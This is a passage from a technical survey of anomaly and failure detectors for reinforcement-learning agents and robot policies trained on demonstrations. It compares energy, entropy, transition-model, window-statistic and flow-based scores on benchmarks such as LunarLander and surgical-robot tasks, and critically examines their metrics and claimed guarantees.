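Suppose an agent has three actions and $\alpha = 1$. Its action values are 10, 9 and 8 near the goal, and 1, 0 and −1 at the start. The agent has passed through both states in thousands of training runs, so they are equally familiar. Their energies are about −10.4 and −1.4, so an energy detector would rate the start as much less familiar. The action probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in both states.

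Unlike cross-entropy, value training fixes the level of the outputs, because the agent fits them to the rewards it receives. But this ties the energy to reward rather than to how often the agent has visited the state. The two can still be correlated. A trained lunar lander agent usually descends under control, where it expects a high reward, and rarely tumbles, where it expects a low one, so an energy detector would flag tumbling. But the detector would also flag a common starting position with a low expected reward, and it would accept a new state whose value the network overestimates.

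### Energy on a policy network

As with a classifier, training usually doesn't determine the energy of a policy's logits, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the action probabilities.

*Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses this energy to decide when a trained agent (the teacher) should choose actions for an agent learning a related task (the student). The teacher chooses actions only if the energy of the current state is below a threshold set using the teacher's training states, and it does so less often as the student learns.

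Their theoretical case resembles the one Liu and colleagues made for classifiers. After the agent takes action $a$, one training step with step size $\eta$ changes minus the energy, at temperature 1, by about

$$\eta\, A(s,a)\Big[\pi_a - \sum_j \pi_j^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the probability of action $j$, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average. The bracketed term is the same as for a classifier. Deng and colleagues show that both factors are nonnegative when the agent takes its best action and already favours it, and conclude that energy tends to fall on visited states as training converges.

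The size of this effect depends on the policy and the action values, so it doesn't measure how often the agent visits a state. Suppose there are two actions, the better one has probability $p$, and their values differ by $g$. Averaged over the policy's choices, the energy falls by $\eta\,p(1-p)(2p-1)g$. With $g = 1$, this is $0.072\eta$ at $p = 0.9$ and only $0.0097\eta$ at $p = 0.99$, so the effect fades as the policy improves. If both actions are equally good, the average change is zero, however often the agent visits the state. If the policy still prefers the worse action, the energy rises. As with classifiers, this calculation ignores that all states share the same network weights.

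Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't cover unvisited states. They therefore add the squared-hinge loss used to fine-tune classifiers, with outlier states collected by taking random actions in the student's environment. The energy then depends partly on how much more or less common a state is in the teacher's training than among the outliers. They report that outliers drawn uniformly from the whole observation space work about as well.

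On grid-navigation and cooking games, their students learned faster and earned more reward than students using other transfer methods. This is indirect evidence about detection, because the benefit depends on the quality of the teacher's advice as well as its timing. The method also assumes that both tasks have the same dynamics and that any relevant difference is visible in the observed state, so it isn't designed to detect a weak engine.

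None of the main benchmarks comparing anomaly detectors on reinforcement-learning tasks included an energy score. These benchmarks are *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), the comparison by Nasvytis and colleagues, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026).

A related proposal applies energy to reward models, which rate a language model's responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) puts the scores of two responses into the energy formula in place of logits. The paper uses energy partly because of the method's results on image benchmarks. Those results may not carry over to reward models, since two excellent responses have a lower energy than two poor ones even if both pairs are equally familiar.

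### Policy entropy

The entropy of a policy, $-\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j$, is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues proposed it as an anomaly score in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020). They argued that training makes an agent more decisive in states it has visited, so high entropy should indicate a new state. Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it avoids the problem of arbitrary shifts.

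They tested this on CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. Each agent trained on four levels, and the novel inputs were images from other levels. They tested only the eight of 40 agents that learned to reach the maximum score. With the fully trained policies, AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, and entropy usually did worse than an autoencoder and two other detectors fitted to the game images. With policies saved after the first training update, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78.

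These results don't fit the explanation well. Entropy did fall during training, but if it had fallen mainly on familiar levels, the trained policies should have been the better detectors. It plausibly fell on new levels too, because an agent that has learned to jump over obstacles may also act decisively when it meets similar obstacles in a new level.

### Four kinds of anomaly

Which score can work depends on what has changed:

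| Anomaly | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted observation | A speed sensor becomes noisy | In the observation, or in how it fits with earlier ones |
| New situation | The agent enters an unseen game level | In the observation |
| Changed dynamics | A cart's wheels slip | In the next state, given the current state and action |
| Faulty action | An engine stays on after the agent switches it off | In the next state, given the action the agent chose |

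Nasvytis and colleagues use two categories, sensory for corrupted observations and semantic for changed dynamics. A new situation fits neither, because the sensors and the physics work as before. If a detector receives the action the agent chose but not the action carried out, a faulty action looks like changed dynamics.

The probability of one step of a run shows why a density over single states can miss the last two kinds. For a state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$,

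$$\log p(s, a, s') = \log p(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) + \log p(s' \mid s, a)$$

A density over states estimates only the first term. A change in dynamics alters the third.

Suppose a push normally raises the cart's speed from 1.0 to 1.4 metres per second, but raises it only to 1.2 when the wheels slip. All three speeds are common in normal runs. If a transition model predicts 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the observed 1.2 is four standard deviations below the prediction.

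The best-known detector of this type is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains several networks to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state from the current state and action. In the version that Mittag and colleagues use, each network draws several samples from its prediction, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample. The score is high only if the samples from all the networks are far from the actual next state.

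A similar-looking detector measures how much the networks disagree. Disagreement depends on the current state and action but not on the actual next state. If the cart's speed and the push are both familiar, the networks all predict 1.4, whatever the cart then does. Disagreement is therefore better suited to detecting new situations than slipping wheels, though slipping may eventually take the cart to states where the networks disagree.

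### Eight detectors on LunarLander

OOD-RL-Bench compares eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The agent observes eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground) and fires one of three engines or none. Mittag and colleagues trained one agent, fitted each detector to 30 of the agent's normal runs, and tested the detectors on nine anomalies, with 20 runs for each. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166.

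They applied five of the anomalies to recordings of normal flights:

- **Noise:** random error added to all eight numbers.
- **Dropout:** numbers randomly set to zero.
- **Correlation break:** the values of some numbers shuffled across time.
- **Regime switch:** all observations shifted and made more variable.
- **Delay:** each observation replaced by one from up to ten steps earlier.

They applied the other four while the agent was flying:

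- **Stuck actuator:** an earlier engine command repeated in place of the agent's choice.
- **Dynamics scaling:** every change in state made larger by a constant factor.
- **Action-conditioned dynamics:** the same, but only when the agent chose the main engine.
- **Gradual drift:** the factor raised slowly over 200 steps.

None of the nine anomalies is clearly a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain under normal physics. The agent also never acted on the corrupted observations, so the recorded anomalies leave out closed-loop effects. A real lander with a noisy sensor would fire its engines at the wrong moments and reach unusual states, which might make the fault easier to detect.

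The main measure is matched-time AUROC, which compares scores from the anomalous part of a run with scores from the same steps of a normal run that started identically. FPR95 here treats anomalies as positive, so it is the share of normal scores that a detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalous ones. All figures are averages over the nine anomalies.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay in steps |
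|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition ensemble (PEDM) | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Window features | Statistics of recent steps, such as mean and slope | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | Density estimated from nearby normal data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
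| Mahalanobis | Distance from the normal average, scaled by covariance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast a run separates from similar normal runs | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The averages hide large differences between anomalies:

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Window features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
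| Dropout | Window features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Window features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | Transition ensemble | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Dynamics scaling | Transition ensemble | 0.927 | 297 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Transition ensemble | 0.636 | 334 |
| Gradual drift | Transition ensemble | 0.869 | 326 |

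The transition ensemble led on all three changes to the dynamics, as expected. Kernel density did best on the stuck actuator even though it ignores actions, because repeating the wrong command soon carries the lander into states that are rare in normal flight. It detected the fault through these states, so it might do worse on a fault that the agent could correct.

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real state from moments earlier, so a density over states scores it as normal. The main sign of a delay is that the observation no longer fits the action and next state recorded with it. Even the transition ensemble, with its threshold set to catch 95% of delayed observations, flagged 85% of the scores from normal data.

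The low AUROC for action-conditioned dynamics may come partly from the labels. The benchmark counts every step after 166 as anomalous, although the physics changes only when the main engine fires. If the engine fired on 30% of those steps and the rest looked normal, even a perfect detector would score only $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. In practice the altered physics also affects later states, so a detector could score higher, but a score of 0.636 doesn't necessarily mean that the detector missed the altered steps.

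The results also depend on how severe the anomaly is. The transition ensemble reached the AUROC of 0.927 shown for dynamics scaling when each change in state was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when each change was 15% larger than normal.

### Score drift and late alarms

A detector's score can change with time during a normal run, which can make a useless detector look good. Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of normal runs as anomalous and measured how well each detector separated it from the earlier part. A score unaffected by time would have an AUROC of 0.5, but Lyapunov divergence reached 0.812. On real anomalies, Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 0.901 when they compared steps before and after the anomaly, but only 0.539 when they compared steps at matched times.

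The transition ensemble was less affected, falling from 0.935 to 0.874. Kernel density was biased in the opposite direction. Its AUROC on normal runs was 0.376, so comparing earlier and later steps would make it look worse than it is. Nasvytis et al. and Danesh and Fern both labelled the steps before an anomaly began as normal and those after as anomalous. They started each anomaly at a random time, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the anomalous steps still come later in each run.

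The delays also show that a high AUROC does not guarantee a prompt alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm before the run ended was given the maximum delay of 334 steps. The transition ensemble had the highest AUROC, but its average delay was 272 steps, and it never raised an alarm for action-conditioned dynamics. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores, so the differences in delay reflect the threshold rules as much as the detectors.

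Short delays can also come from false alarms. A detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would have an average delay of just under 100 steps. The cumulative sum was the fastest detector on action-conditioned dynamics, with a delay of 146 steps. But its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so many of its alarms were probably unrelated to the fault. A fair comparison would give every detector the same false-alarm rate per run, for example by conformal calibration on whole runs.

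For dynamics scaling, the window features seem more practical than the transition ensemble. Their AUROC was slightly lower (0.899 versus 0.927), but they raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

All these figures come from one trained agent in one simulated environment, where each observation is eight numbers. Kernel density in particular works much worse with many dimensions, so its results may not carry over to an agent that uses a camera.

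### Predicting from observations alone

Danesh and Fern tested prediction error on a wider range of tasks, though with an older method. Their detector uses recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, to predict a distribution over the next observation without using the agent's action. This can still work because a fixed policy usually chooses similar actions after similar observations, but it makes the detector specific to that policy. If a retrained agent moved differently, the predictions could be wrong even if the physics hadn't changed.

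The tests covered seven simulated tasks, including LunarLander and several walking robots, with four sensor faults and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity. Each combination had 1,000 anomalous runs. The anomalies were kept mild enough that the agent didn't fail soon afterwards, because a crash is easy to detect and an alarm is useless by then. The agent acted on the corrupted observations, so the tests were closed-loop.

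On six of the seven tasks, the detector's average AUROC for sensor faults was at least 0.98. For changed dynamics, average AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.87 on all seven. Memory raised average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89 on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one made slow sensor drift easier to detect but sensor shutdown harder to detect.

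Danesh and Fern raised alarms by applying a cumulative sum to the prediction errors. Average delays were 3 to 7 steps, but the detector raised an alarm on 7% to 17% of normal steps. Random alarms on 10% of steps would have an average delay of about 9 steps, so the short delays are weak evidence of fast detection. Danesh and Fern call the false-alarm rates far too high for practical use.

### Changes that only show over several steps

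Once the anomaly begins in Nasvytis and colleagues' tests with correlated noise, each noise value depends on the one before:

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise, and a $\phi$ near 1 makes each value close to the one before. In another version, each value depends on the one two steps earlier.

DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics for each observed quantity in its ten-step window and passes them to an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. DEXTER averages the results over all quantities.

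When the observation contained only noise, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step, about chance level, while DEXTER had 0.89 and 0.83. With a cumulative sum added to each method, DEXTER raised the alarm after 20 and 28 steps, respectively, and PEDM never did within the 200-step run.

PEDM was far better at detecting large, sudden changes. The table shows AUROCs on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The changes affected actions, body mass or external forces.

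| Size of change | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Severe | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

PEDM with a cumulative sum detected the severe changes within 3 steps on average, while DEXTER needed at least 50. DEXTER did worse on severe changes than on minor ones, possibly because a severe change tips the pole over before DEXTER's ten-step window contains enough anomalous data. A high AUROC also didn't always lead to an alarm. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe external force, but its cumulative sum didn't cross the threshold before the run ended.

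DEEDEE, a detector by Aljaafari and colleagues, replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with the window's mean and a similarity measure. The similarity is a constant times $e^{-d/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the nine before it. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 of 24 tests with correlated noise. It averaged 0.86 when the noise affected only the observations and 0.79 when it affected the state itself, while DEXTER averaged 0.81 and 0.70. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

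Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why two such simple statistics detect correlation. A calculation for pure noise with a fixed variance of 1 suggests an answer. If successive values are independent, high and low values tend to cancel, and the mean of ten has a standard deviation of 0.32. If successive values have a correlation of 0.95, they cancel much less, and the standard deviation is 0.92. The average of $d$ falls from 18 to about 4, because neighbouring values are more alike. Correlation therefore changes both statistics a lot, even though each single value has the same distribution.

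Like DEXTER, DEEDEE is weak on severe changes. On Reacher, it scored AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.72 on five severe changes, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of them. DEEDEE also requires choosing two settings, and the researchers tuned $\sigma$ on 100 additional runs. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining a window-based detector with a transition model, and this suggestion also fits the OOD-RL-Bench results.

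### A claimed guarantee on detection

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, argue that existing transition models fail to detect new situations because they only test whether the dynamics have changed. They propose detecting both new situations and changed dynamics with five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one compresses and reconstructs the next state, with the current state as an additional input, and the reconstruction error is the anomaly score. A transition that was rare in training should have a high error in either case. However, the encoder receives the actual next state, so the model may reconstruct an implausible one accurately, as other autoencoders do.

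They tested the detector on LunarLander, Ant (a four-legged robot), Pendulum and CartPole. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four tasks. The dropout method measures how much an agent's outputs vary when parts of its network are randomly switched off. A dash means the researchers considered that test unsuitable for that method.

| What changed | Conditional autoencoders | PEDM | DEXTER | Dropout uncertainty |
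|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states, normal environment | 0.84 | – | – | 0.83 |
| Physical parameters, such as gravity | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Randomly altered actions | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.79 | – |

The new detector's advantage is that it does reasonably well on all three, though another method was about as good on rare states and altered actions. The researchers drew the new physical parameters at random from wide ranges that included the training values, so some of the altered environments may have been nearly normal, which would lower every method's AUROC.

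Prashant and colleagues also claim to guarantee that the detector catches a chosen share of anomalies, $1 - \delta$. They set the threshold at the $\delta$-quantile of the reconstruction errors from normal transitions. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a single autoencoder, the detector flags any transition whose error is above the lowest 5% of normal errors. It would catch at least 95% of anomalies if their errors are generally no lower than normal ones, but it would also flag 95% of normal transitions.

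Raising $\delta$ to 0.95 reduces false alarms to 5% of normal transitions, but the guaranteed detection rate also falls to 5%. For a single autoencoder, the guarantee is therefore only that the detector does no worse than chance. The full detector flags a transition only if all five errors are above the threshold. This reduces false alarms, as intended, but it can also push detection below the guaranteed rate. The AUROCs don't depend on the threshold, so they are better evidence that the detector works.

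## Detecting failures of robot policies trained on demonstrations

A policy trained on demonstrations usually has no reward signal for a monitor to check. Engineers have recordings of successful demonstrations and, after some testing, successful runs of the policy, but they seldom have many failed runs, because collecting them takes time and can damage the robot. Most monitors therefore learn only from successful runs and flag whatever differs from them, which makes failure detection a form of OOD detection.

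### How the policies choose actions

Most of these policies predict a chunk of several actions from each observation, a method called action chunking. The robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk before the policy predicts a new one. Each observation combines features of the camera images with readings of the robot's own position. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses action chunking to make two robot arms fold a towel, with 4,176 numbers in each observation and 320 in each chunk.

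A diffusion policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the observation. A flow-matching policy learns a velocity field that carries the random numbers to a finished chunk of actions, usually in fewer steps. Vision-language-action (VLA) models also take a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl". Among these, OpenVLA generates actions token by token, as a language model generates text, while π0 and π0.5 use flow matching. When generation starts from random numbers, the same observation can lead to quite different chunks that may both be correct, such as one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right.

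A monitor can compute its score from the observation, the policy's internal features, or the spread of several sampled action chunks. It can also use a separate model to predict what the cameras should show next, then compare the prediction with what they record.

### Flow-based scores of observations

Xu and colleagues fit a flow to the observations in successful demonstrations. For an observation $O$ and a sample of Gaussian noise $Z$, a network $f$ learns to predict the direction from one to the other at every point on the line between them:

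$$O[s] = O + s(Z - O), \qquad f(O[s], s) \approx Z - O$$

Running the flow from a new observation to noise gives an estimate of $Z$, and the score, logpZO, is the squared length of that estimate. Familiar observations should end up where Gaussian noise is common, and unfamiliar ones further out. The score omits the term in the flow's log density that accounts for stretching, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so it reflects density in the noise space rather than the density of observations.

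The appendix to the paper estimates $Z$ in a single step, as $O + f(O, 0)$. At $s = 0$ the network receives only $O$. If the noise is independent of the observation, the best prediction of $Z - O$ is its average, $-O$, so the estimate of $Z$ is zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every familiar observation a score of zero. The score then measures how badly the network reproduces its input with the sign reversed, which is closer to a reconstruction error without a bottleneck than to a density. Training does not prevent the network from reproducing some novel observations equally well.

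Leaving out the stretching term seems to help. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compared logpZO, which omits this term, with the full log density on single camera frames. On BotFails, the paper's collection of ten household and industrial tasks performed by a remote-controlled robot, AUROC was 0.65 for logpZO and 0.58 for the full density. On soldering by a learned policy, the figures were 0.83 and 0.76. An autoencoder's reconstruction error reached 0.81 on soldering but only 0.50 on BotFails.

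Their own detector, FIDeL, did better than all of these, at 0.71 and 0.87. It divides each image into patches and stores the mean and standard deviation of each patch's features at every step of the demonstrations. For a new image, it finds the way of matching the current patches to the stored ones that gives the smallest overall difference at each step, then uses the lowest value across all steps. A robot therefore doesn't look abnormal merely because it works more slowly than the demonstrator.

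### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on familiar data. The anomaly score is the distance between their outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs because the second network wasn't trained to match the first on them.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies RND to the features that the policy computes from its observations. RND can then be trained on as few as ten successful runs, but its score can't detect anything those features leave out. Xu and colleagues give the two networks both the observation and the predicted action chunk. In either version, the second network may also match the first accurately on a novel input, much as an autoencoder may reconstruct a novel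 input accurately.

### Scores from a world model

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a world model, a kind of transition model that here predicts camera images, for surgical robots. It receives compressed versions of the last four camera images and the next four commands, and learns a distribution over the compressed image four steps later. Once the actual image arrives, the monitor maps it back through the flow to noise and uses the squared length of the result as the score, much as logpZO does. Unlike logpZO's score, this one depends on whether the image fits the images and commands before it.

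Huang and colleagues also tried two other scores from the same model: the distance between the actual image and a single predicted image (prediction error), and the spread of 16 predicted images. With images from a camera on the robot's wrist, the flow score detected 95.6% of failed runs, prediction error 19.7%, and the spread 4.1%. Like ensemble disagreement in reinforcement learning, the spread doesn't depend on what actually happens. Prediction error does, but it also rises with normal variation. If tissue can settle in several harmless positions, a single prediction will be far from some of them, so the threshold has to be high enough to allow for that.

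The commands also help detection. Without them, the flow score detected 83.4% of failures. Detection fell most when the camera kept repeating old images, from nine runs in ten to two in ten. A still image looks normal when the robot is at rest, but it doesn't fit a command to move.

The world model's score can also miss a problem already present in the earlier images, because it takes those images as given. When a needle started in an unfamiliar place and the monitor used a fixed camera, the world model detected 3 of 20 failures, while logpZO detected 19.

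### Disagreement among sampled actions

The variance of sampled actions is a poor measure of a policy's uncertainty if several different actions are correct. Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle at position −1 or 1, and half the sampled action chunks go to each side, so the variance is 1. A policy that spreads its samples evenly between −1 and 1 is more uncertain, but its variance is only 0.33. Entropy ranks the two correctly. With ten equal bins, it is 0.69 for the first policy and 2.30 for the second. Römer and colleagues compute such an entropy for each dimension of each future action in a chunk, and sum the values to get their action-chunk entropy.

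Agia developed a related score, STAC, that compares successive chunks. Chunks predicted a few steps apart overlap in time, so the policy predicts the same future steps twice. STAC measures how much the predicted distribution changed between the two. A policy that switches repeatedly between left and right gets a high score. Römer and colleagues point out that a normal decision can also raise the score, because the samples go from evenly divided between left and right to all on one side.

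Both scores miss failures where the policy is confidently wrong. On simulated tasks where the robots mostly failed in a consistent way, such as stalling or drifting off course, STAC detected only 44% of the failures. Agia therefore pairs STAC with a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. Together they detected 93% of the failures, but raised false alarms on 7% more of the successful runs than STAC alone.

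### Classifiers trained on failed runs

A classifier can learn from failed runs if they are available, but the label usually applies only to the run as a whole. SAFE, an earlier classifier, labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal steps before anything goes wrong.

Park and colleagues avoid this by comparing peaks. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, is a recurrent network that reads a VLA model's internal action features and outputs a failure score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 at each step. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, training minimises

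$$\max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{failed}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{successful}}\big)$$

With a margin $m$ of 0.5, a failed run that peaks at 0.7 and a successful one that peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.2. This loss doesn't determine which step of the failed run should have the high score. A second loss pushes the average score after the largest jump in the failed run's score above the average before it.

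Most of the detector's accuracy comes from the first loss. With OpenVLA, the first loss alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.825, and adding the second raised it to 0.843. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs accepted, so a detector that flags every run gets 0.5. Giving every step of a run the same label lowered accuracy by about 19 points.

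### How the scores compare

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg and assembling a frame, with up to 2,000 runs per test. They raised one camera by 10 cm partway through some runs to imitate a bumped camera. logpZO came first in nine or ten of 16 comparisons (the paper gives both figures), STAC in four and RND in two. Choosing the best score for each test after seeing the results gave an average balanced accuracy of about 76%, but an engineer would have to choose a score beforehand. On two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill, the same calculation gave 74%, with at most 50 runs per test.

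Four later studies compared logpZO with other scores on the same data. The Park row averages three simulated tests on tasks used to train the detectors.

| Study and measure | logpZO | RND | Action entropy | STAC | The study's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Park and colleagues, balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
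| Huang and colleagues, failures detected (wrist camera) | 62% | 42% | 29% | – | 96% |
| Rolland and colleagues, AUROC on soldering | 0.83 | – | – | 0.54 | 0.87 |

logpZO beat RND in all three studies that tested both, though only narrowly in the first. Its order relative to action entropy is less stable. Some of this may come from the setup, because Park and colleagues drew only ten chunks per step for action entropy and STAC, whereas Xu and colleagues drew 256 for STAC. They also gave logpZO and the other OOD scores examples of failed runs, which those scores don't normally use.

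The study's own detector came first in every row, but some of these leads depend on conditions that the averages don't show. Huang and colleagues' world model detected only 46% of failures with the fixed camera, about the same as logpZO's 47%. Römer and colleagues chose each method's averaging window length and threshold type using its results on the same five tasks they report. On a block-stacking task, their detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for the distance from an observation's features to the nearest cluster of familiar ones.

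False-alarm rates differed much more than accuracies. Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both RND and action entropy exceed their thresholds. With a threshold set separately at each step, which gives no guarantee for the whole run, it detected 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. With a conformal band, false alarms fell to 16% and detection to 72%. Huang and colleagues' wrist-camera monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%), and its false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% over four training runs.

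If a policy fails in 10 of 100 runs, FIPER at these rates would give about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. With the conformal band, it would give about 7 correct alarms and 14 false ones, and the surgical monitor would give about 10 and 2. The comparison gives the surgical monitor an advantage because its successful test runs took place under normal conditions, while Römer and colleagues' tests included successes in altered ones.

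### New tasks and longer runs

Park and colleagues kept some tasks out of the detectors' training. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the same three simulated tests as before: OpenVLA and π0 on one benchmark, and π0.5 on another.

| Detector | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| SAFE (feed-forward version) | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.70 | 0.59 |
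| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Action entropy | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RND | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The classifiers stayed ahead, and logpZO overtook the Mahalanobis score. RND was close to useless on unseen tasks. Familiarity scores are less reliable here because a new task makes the features unfamiliar even if the robot does everything right. Action entropy depends less on what the task looks like, which may be why its performance dropped only slightly.

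On a real robot arm, logpZO had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on unseen kitchen tasks and 0.66 on unseen tasks with cubes. Hide-and-Seek had 0.97 and 0.91 on the same tasks. The thresholds in all these tests allowed false alarms on 15% to 25% of normal runs, so the results don't show how the detectors would rank under a stricter limit.

Less evidence is available about longer runs. Agia's running total of STAC scores grows with the length of a run, and failed runs tend to be longer because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Römer and colleagues found that such totals worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. On those tasks, the total reflected the extra time as much as the inconsistent actions, and the alarm came late. A score from a single step wrongly flagged most successful runs. Summing scores over a short recent window reduced these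 false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

The surgical monitor uses a window of eight steps. Huang and colleagues expect that monitoring longer procedures, such as suturing, would also require information about the current phase of the task, but they haven't tested this.

### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking failures

When Xu and colleagues replaced the usual white or grey towel in the cleaning task with a green one, the diffusion policy still succeeded in about half of its runs. With thresholds set on normal runs, most of the scores flagged nearly all runs on some of the altered real-world tasks, including the successes. Xu and colleagues argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the altered conditions helped, but an engineer can do that only after the change is known.

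One remedy is to combine scores, as FIPER does by raising an alarm only when both the observation score and the disagreement among the policy's sampled actions are high. The green towel changes the observation, but if the policy can still handle the task, its sampled actions should agree and FIPER should not raise an alarm. Requiring both scores to be high made a large difference in Römer and colleagues' tests. With the same type of threshold, a version that raised an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

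FIDeL instead uses a vision-language model to identify the anomaly and classify it as harmless or a threat to the task. The model runs when enough patches of an image exceed their thresholds. It receives a description of the task, the current image, the matching image from a demonstration, and a map of the unusual patches. Rolland and colleagues give a person walking past in the background and stray screws on the workbench as examples of harmless anomalies, and a spilled cup and a dropped soldering iron as examples of real failures.

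The filter removes only some of the false alarms. On soldering, without the filter, the share of normal images that FIDeL accepted fell by 23 percentage points when harmless anomalies were counted as normal. With the filter, FIDeL detected 85.8% of the images that showed failures and accepted 74.8% of the others, but the filter also dismissed a few real failures. About a quarter of normal images still raised an alarm, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop often. Each call to the model also takes time, so frequent false alarms would slow the monitor.

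The opposite problem is that the scores can miss failures that look familiar. Huang and colleagues tested 20 kinds of failure on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot, with 320 failed runs in all. The table shows how many failed runs each score detected for four of the 20 kinds. The image scores use images from the wrist camera.

| Failure | World-model flow score | logpZO | RND | Action entropy |
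|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood obscures the view of the needle | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The gripper holds the needle insecurely | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The needle slips | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The camera repeats old images | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Blood makes individual images look unusual, so the observation scores detect it. A slipping needle may look normal in every image but move in a way that doesn't match the commands, and only the world model detected it reliably. For the frozen camera, Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough. Software could test whether successive images are identical.

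The experimenters caused 230 of the 320 failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or moving an object. The world model detected 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policies produced on their own, so the overall detection rate of 95.6% may be too optimistic for ordinary use.

Even the world model would miss some failures, because it uses only a short window. Rolland and colleagues mention a robot that has to press buttons in a certain order. Each press can look exactly like one in a demonstration even if the order is wrong. FIDeL is especially likely to miss this error because it compares each image with every step of the demonstrations and accepts the best match.

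### Whether the alarm comes in time

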